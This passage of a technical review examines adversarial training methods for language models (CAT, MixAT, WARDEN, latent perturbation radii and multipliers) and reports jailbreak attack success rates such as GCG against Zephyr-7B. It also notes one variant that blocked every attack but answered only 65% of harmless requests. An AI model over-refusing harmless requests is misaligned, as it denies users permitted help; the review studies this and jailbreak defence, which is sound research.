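MixAT (2025) combines continuous perturbations with some discrete attacks and uses about as much compute as CAT. In *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models*, Zhang, Birrell and colleagues (2026) retested the earlier methods and introduced WARDEN, which gives more weight to training examples with a high adversarial loss.

In their tests, GCG succeeded on 15% of requests against the released CAT version of Zephyr-7B and on 22.5% against their own reproduction, compared with the 5% that Xhonneux and colleagues had reported. Each team tested 40 requests, so one request changes the rate by 2.5 percentage points, and the two sets of requests may have differed.

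WARDEN reduced the average success rate across four kinds of attack in most settings. The reductions were largest where attacks had succeeded most often against the base method, as with CAPO on Mistral-7B, where the rate fell from 44.1% to 20.6%. For CAT on the same model, it fell from 10.0% to 5.6%, or from 16 successes in 160 attempts to 9. On Llama-3-8B, one variant blocked every attack but answered only 65% of harmless requests, so a low attack success rate can come from refusing too much.

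Theoretical work has also begun to address why training against embedding perturbations helps models resist changes to the text. *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (2026) analyses a simplified linear model in which the adversary perturbs embeddings within a fixed radius during training and alters the end of the input during testing.

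### Multipliers in language-model training

WARDEN does have a multiplier, but it puts a price on something else. For each batch, the method minimises

λρ + (λ + κ) · log(the average of exp(L / (λ + κ)))

where L is the adversarial loss on one example, ρ limits how far the weights on the examples may depart from equality, and κ is a constant that keeps the calculation stable. Take two examples with losses of 1 and 3. If λ + κ is 10, they get 45% and 55% of the weight. If it is 1, they get 12% and 88%. WRM's adversary pays to move an image, whereas this one pays to count some examples more than others. The embedding search underneath still has its fixed radius. Zhang and colleagues found that a fixed λ did substantially worse than one that adapts to each batch, but this says nothing about a fixed price on distance.

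*ARCH* (2021), an earlier method for language tasks, also has a λ alongside a fixed radius. This λ multiplies the change in the model's output under attack, as β does in TRADES.

The closest relative of a learned price on distance comes from Fu and Barez (2025), in *Same Question, Different Words*. They wanted models to answer equally well however a user phrases a question. Their adversary looks for the longest perturbation of the hidden activations that leaves the meaning alone, and they use the loss on the correct answer to judge whether it has:

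maximise ‖δ‖ subject to |J(δ) − J(0)| ≤ c

Here J(δ) is the loss with the perturbation and c is the largest change allowed. A multiplier replaces the limit, and the search updates it after each change to δ:

log λ ← log λ + α · λ · (J(δ) − J(0) − c)

With α = 0.1 and λ = 1, a loss that is 0.5 over the limit raises λ to about 1.05. This reverses the roles in WRM, because the adversary gains from distance and pays for raising the loss. It does not look for the worst perturbation, only for a distant one with a similar loss. (The update also leaves out the absolute value, so a perturbation that lowers the loss by more than c breaks the limit and still makes λ fall.)

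Projected gradient steps could enforce this limit, although Fu and Barez say they can't. There is no formula for the nearest permitted point, but the bisection that Laidlaw and colleagues used for LPIPS would work here too. Shrinking δ towards zero brings the loss back to J(0), so some shorter perturbation always satisfies the limit.

The evidence for long perturbations is a modest correlation. Fu and Barez compared 100 questions with ten paraphrases of each in Llama-2-13B-chat, and found a rank correlation of 0.36 between a question's distance from its worst paraphrase and the drop in answer quality. Their training raised the worst-case win rate, which compares the model's worst answer to each question with GPT-4's answer, by 0.5 to 4 points over ordinary fine-tuning. The low end of that range is very small for a test of 100 questions. They didn't test jailbreaks, so their results don't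 show whether a multiplier would improve on the radius in CAT or latent adversarial training.

### What a radius means inside a model

Casper and colleagues concede that the size of a perturbation to a model's hidden states is difficult to interpret or to choose in a principled way. Anyone can see what a radius of 8/255 does to an image, but nobody can look at a perturbed activation and judge whether the text still means the same thing. Casper and colleagues also point out that some hidden states don't correspond to any real input, so there may be no text to judge.

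The average length of an embedding is a partial reference point for choosing ε. Xhonneux and colleagues mostly set ε between 0.05 and 0.1 times this length. (For two models, the text gives 0.1 for CAT but the appendix gives 0.3.) Two embeddings of average length at right angles to each other are 1.41 lengths apart, so a radius like this would not normally reach another token. A real attacker replaces or adds whole tokens, which puts the attack outside the set of perturbations used in training, unlike the attacks in standard image tests. Only the trained model's resistance to actual prompts can therefore justify a larger or smaller radius.

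Hidden layers lack even this reference point, because the typical size of the activations can differ between layers. If activations have length 10 in one layer and 100 in another, a radius of 2 allows a 20% change in the first and 2% in the second. To compare layers fairly, Casper and colleagues made the radius a fixed share of the activations' length in each batch. When Sheshadri and colleagues applied the attack to an earlier layer in an unlearning experiment, they had to reduce the radius for the model to unlearn. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) uses a radius of 2.0, a third of the 6.0 in the jailbreak baseline, but without the models' activation sizes, the radii are weak evidence of which adversary is stronger.

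Activations within one layer also vary more in some directions than in others. Sheshadri and colleagues call an ordinary norm ball "arguably unnatural" for this reason. They tried whitening, which rescales the space so that activations vary equally in every direction. If activations normally vary by 1 in one direction and by 10 in another, a whitened radius of 0.5 allows changes of 0.5 and 5. In an experiment on making a model forget the Harry Potter books, the model trained with whitening forgot less but kept more of its general ability. They also changed how they trained the weights, so whitening may not be the cause. Casper and colleagues rescaled each neuron by its standard deviation and found no clear difference.

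### Would a multiplier avoid the problem?

The multiplier on squared distance depends even more on the scale of the activations than the radius does. Suppose a layer's activations become s times as large and the next layer compensates, so that the model's output stays the same. The gradient with respect to the activations is then s times smaller. To keep the same relative perturbation, the trainer has to multiply the radius by s but divide the multiplier by s².

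Sharing one multiplier between layers would make this worse. If two layers are equally sensitive to a given percentage change but have activations of length 10 and 100, the gradient is ten times as large in the first layer. A shared λ therefore makes that layer's perturbation ten times as long, and a hundred times as large as a share of the activations. The trainer could fix this by measuring distance relative to each layer's scale, but that would solve the same problem for a shared radius equally well.

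If training updates the layers below the perturbation, the model could also learn to produce larger activations, which would make a fixed radius relatively smaller. With a fixed penalty weight instead of a fixed radius, the relative size of the perturbations would shrink even faster. Setting the radius as a fraction of the current activations' size, as Casper and colleagues did when comparing layers, prevents the radius from becoming relatively smaller as activations grow.

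Fu and Barez's limit on the loss doesn't depend on the units of the hidden layer, because a given rise in loss means the same thing wherever the perturbation enters. A trainer could measure how much real paraphrases change the loss and set the threshold c accordingly. This advantage comes from limiting the loss rather than from the multiplier that enforces the limit, and someone still has to choose c.
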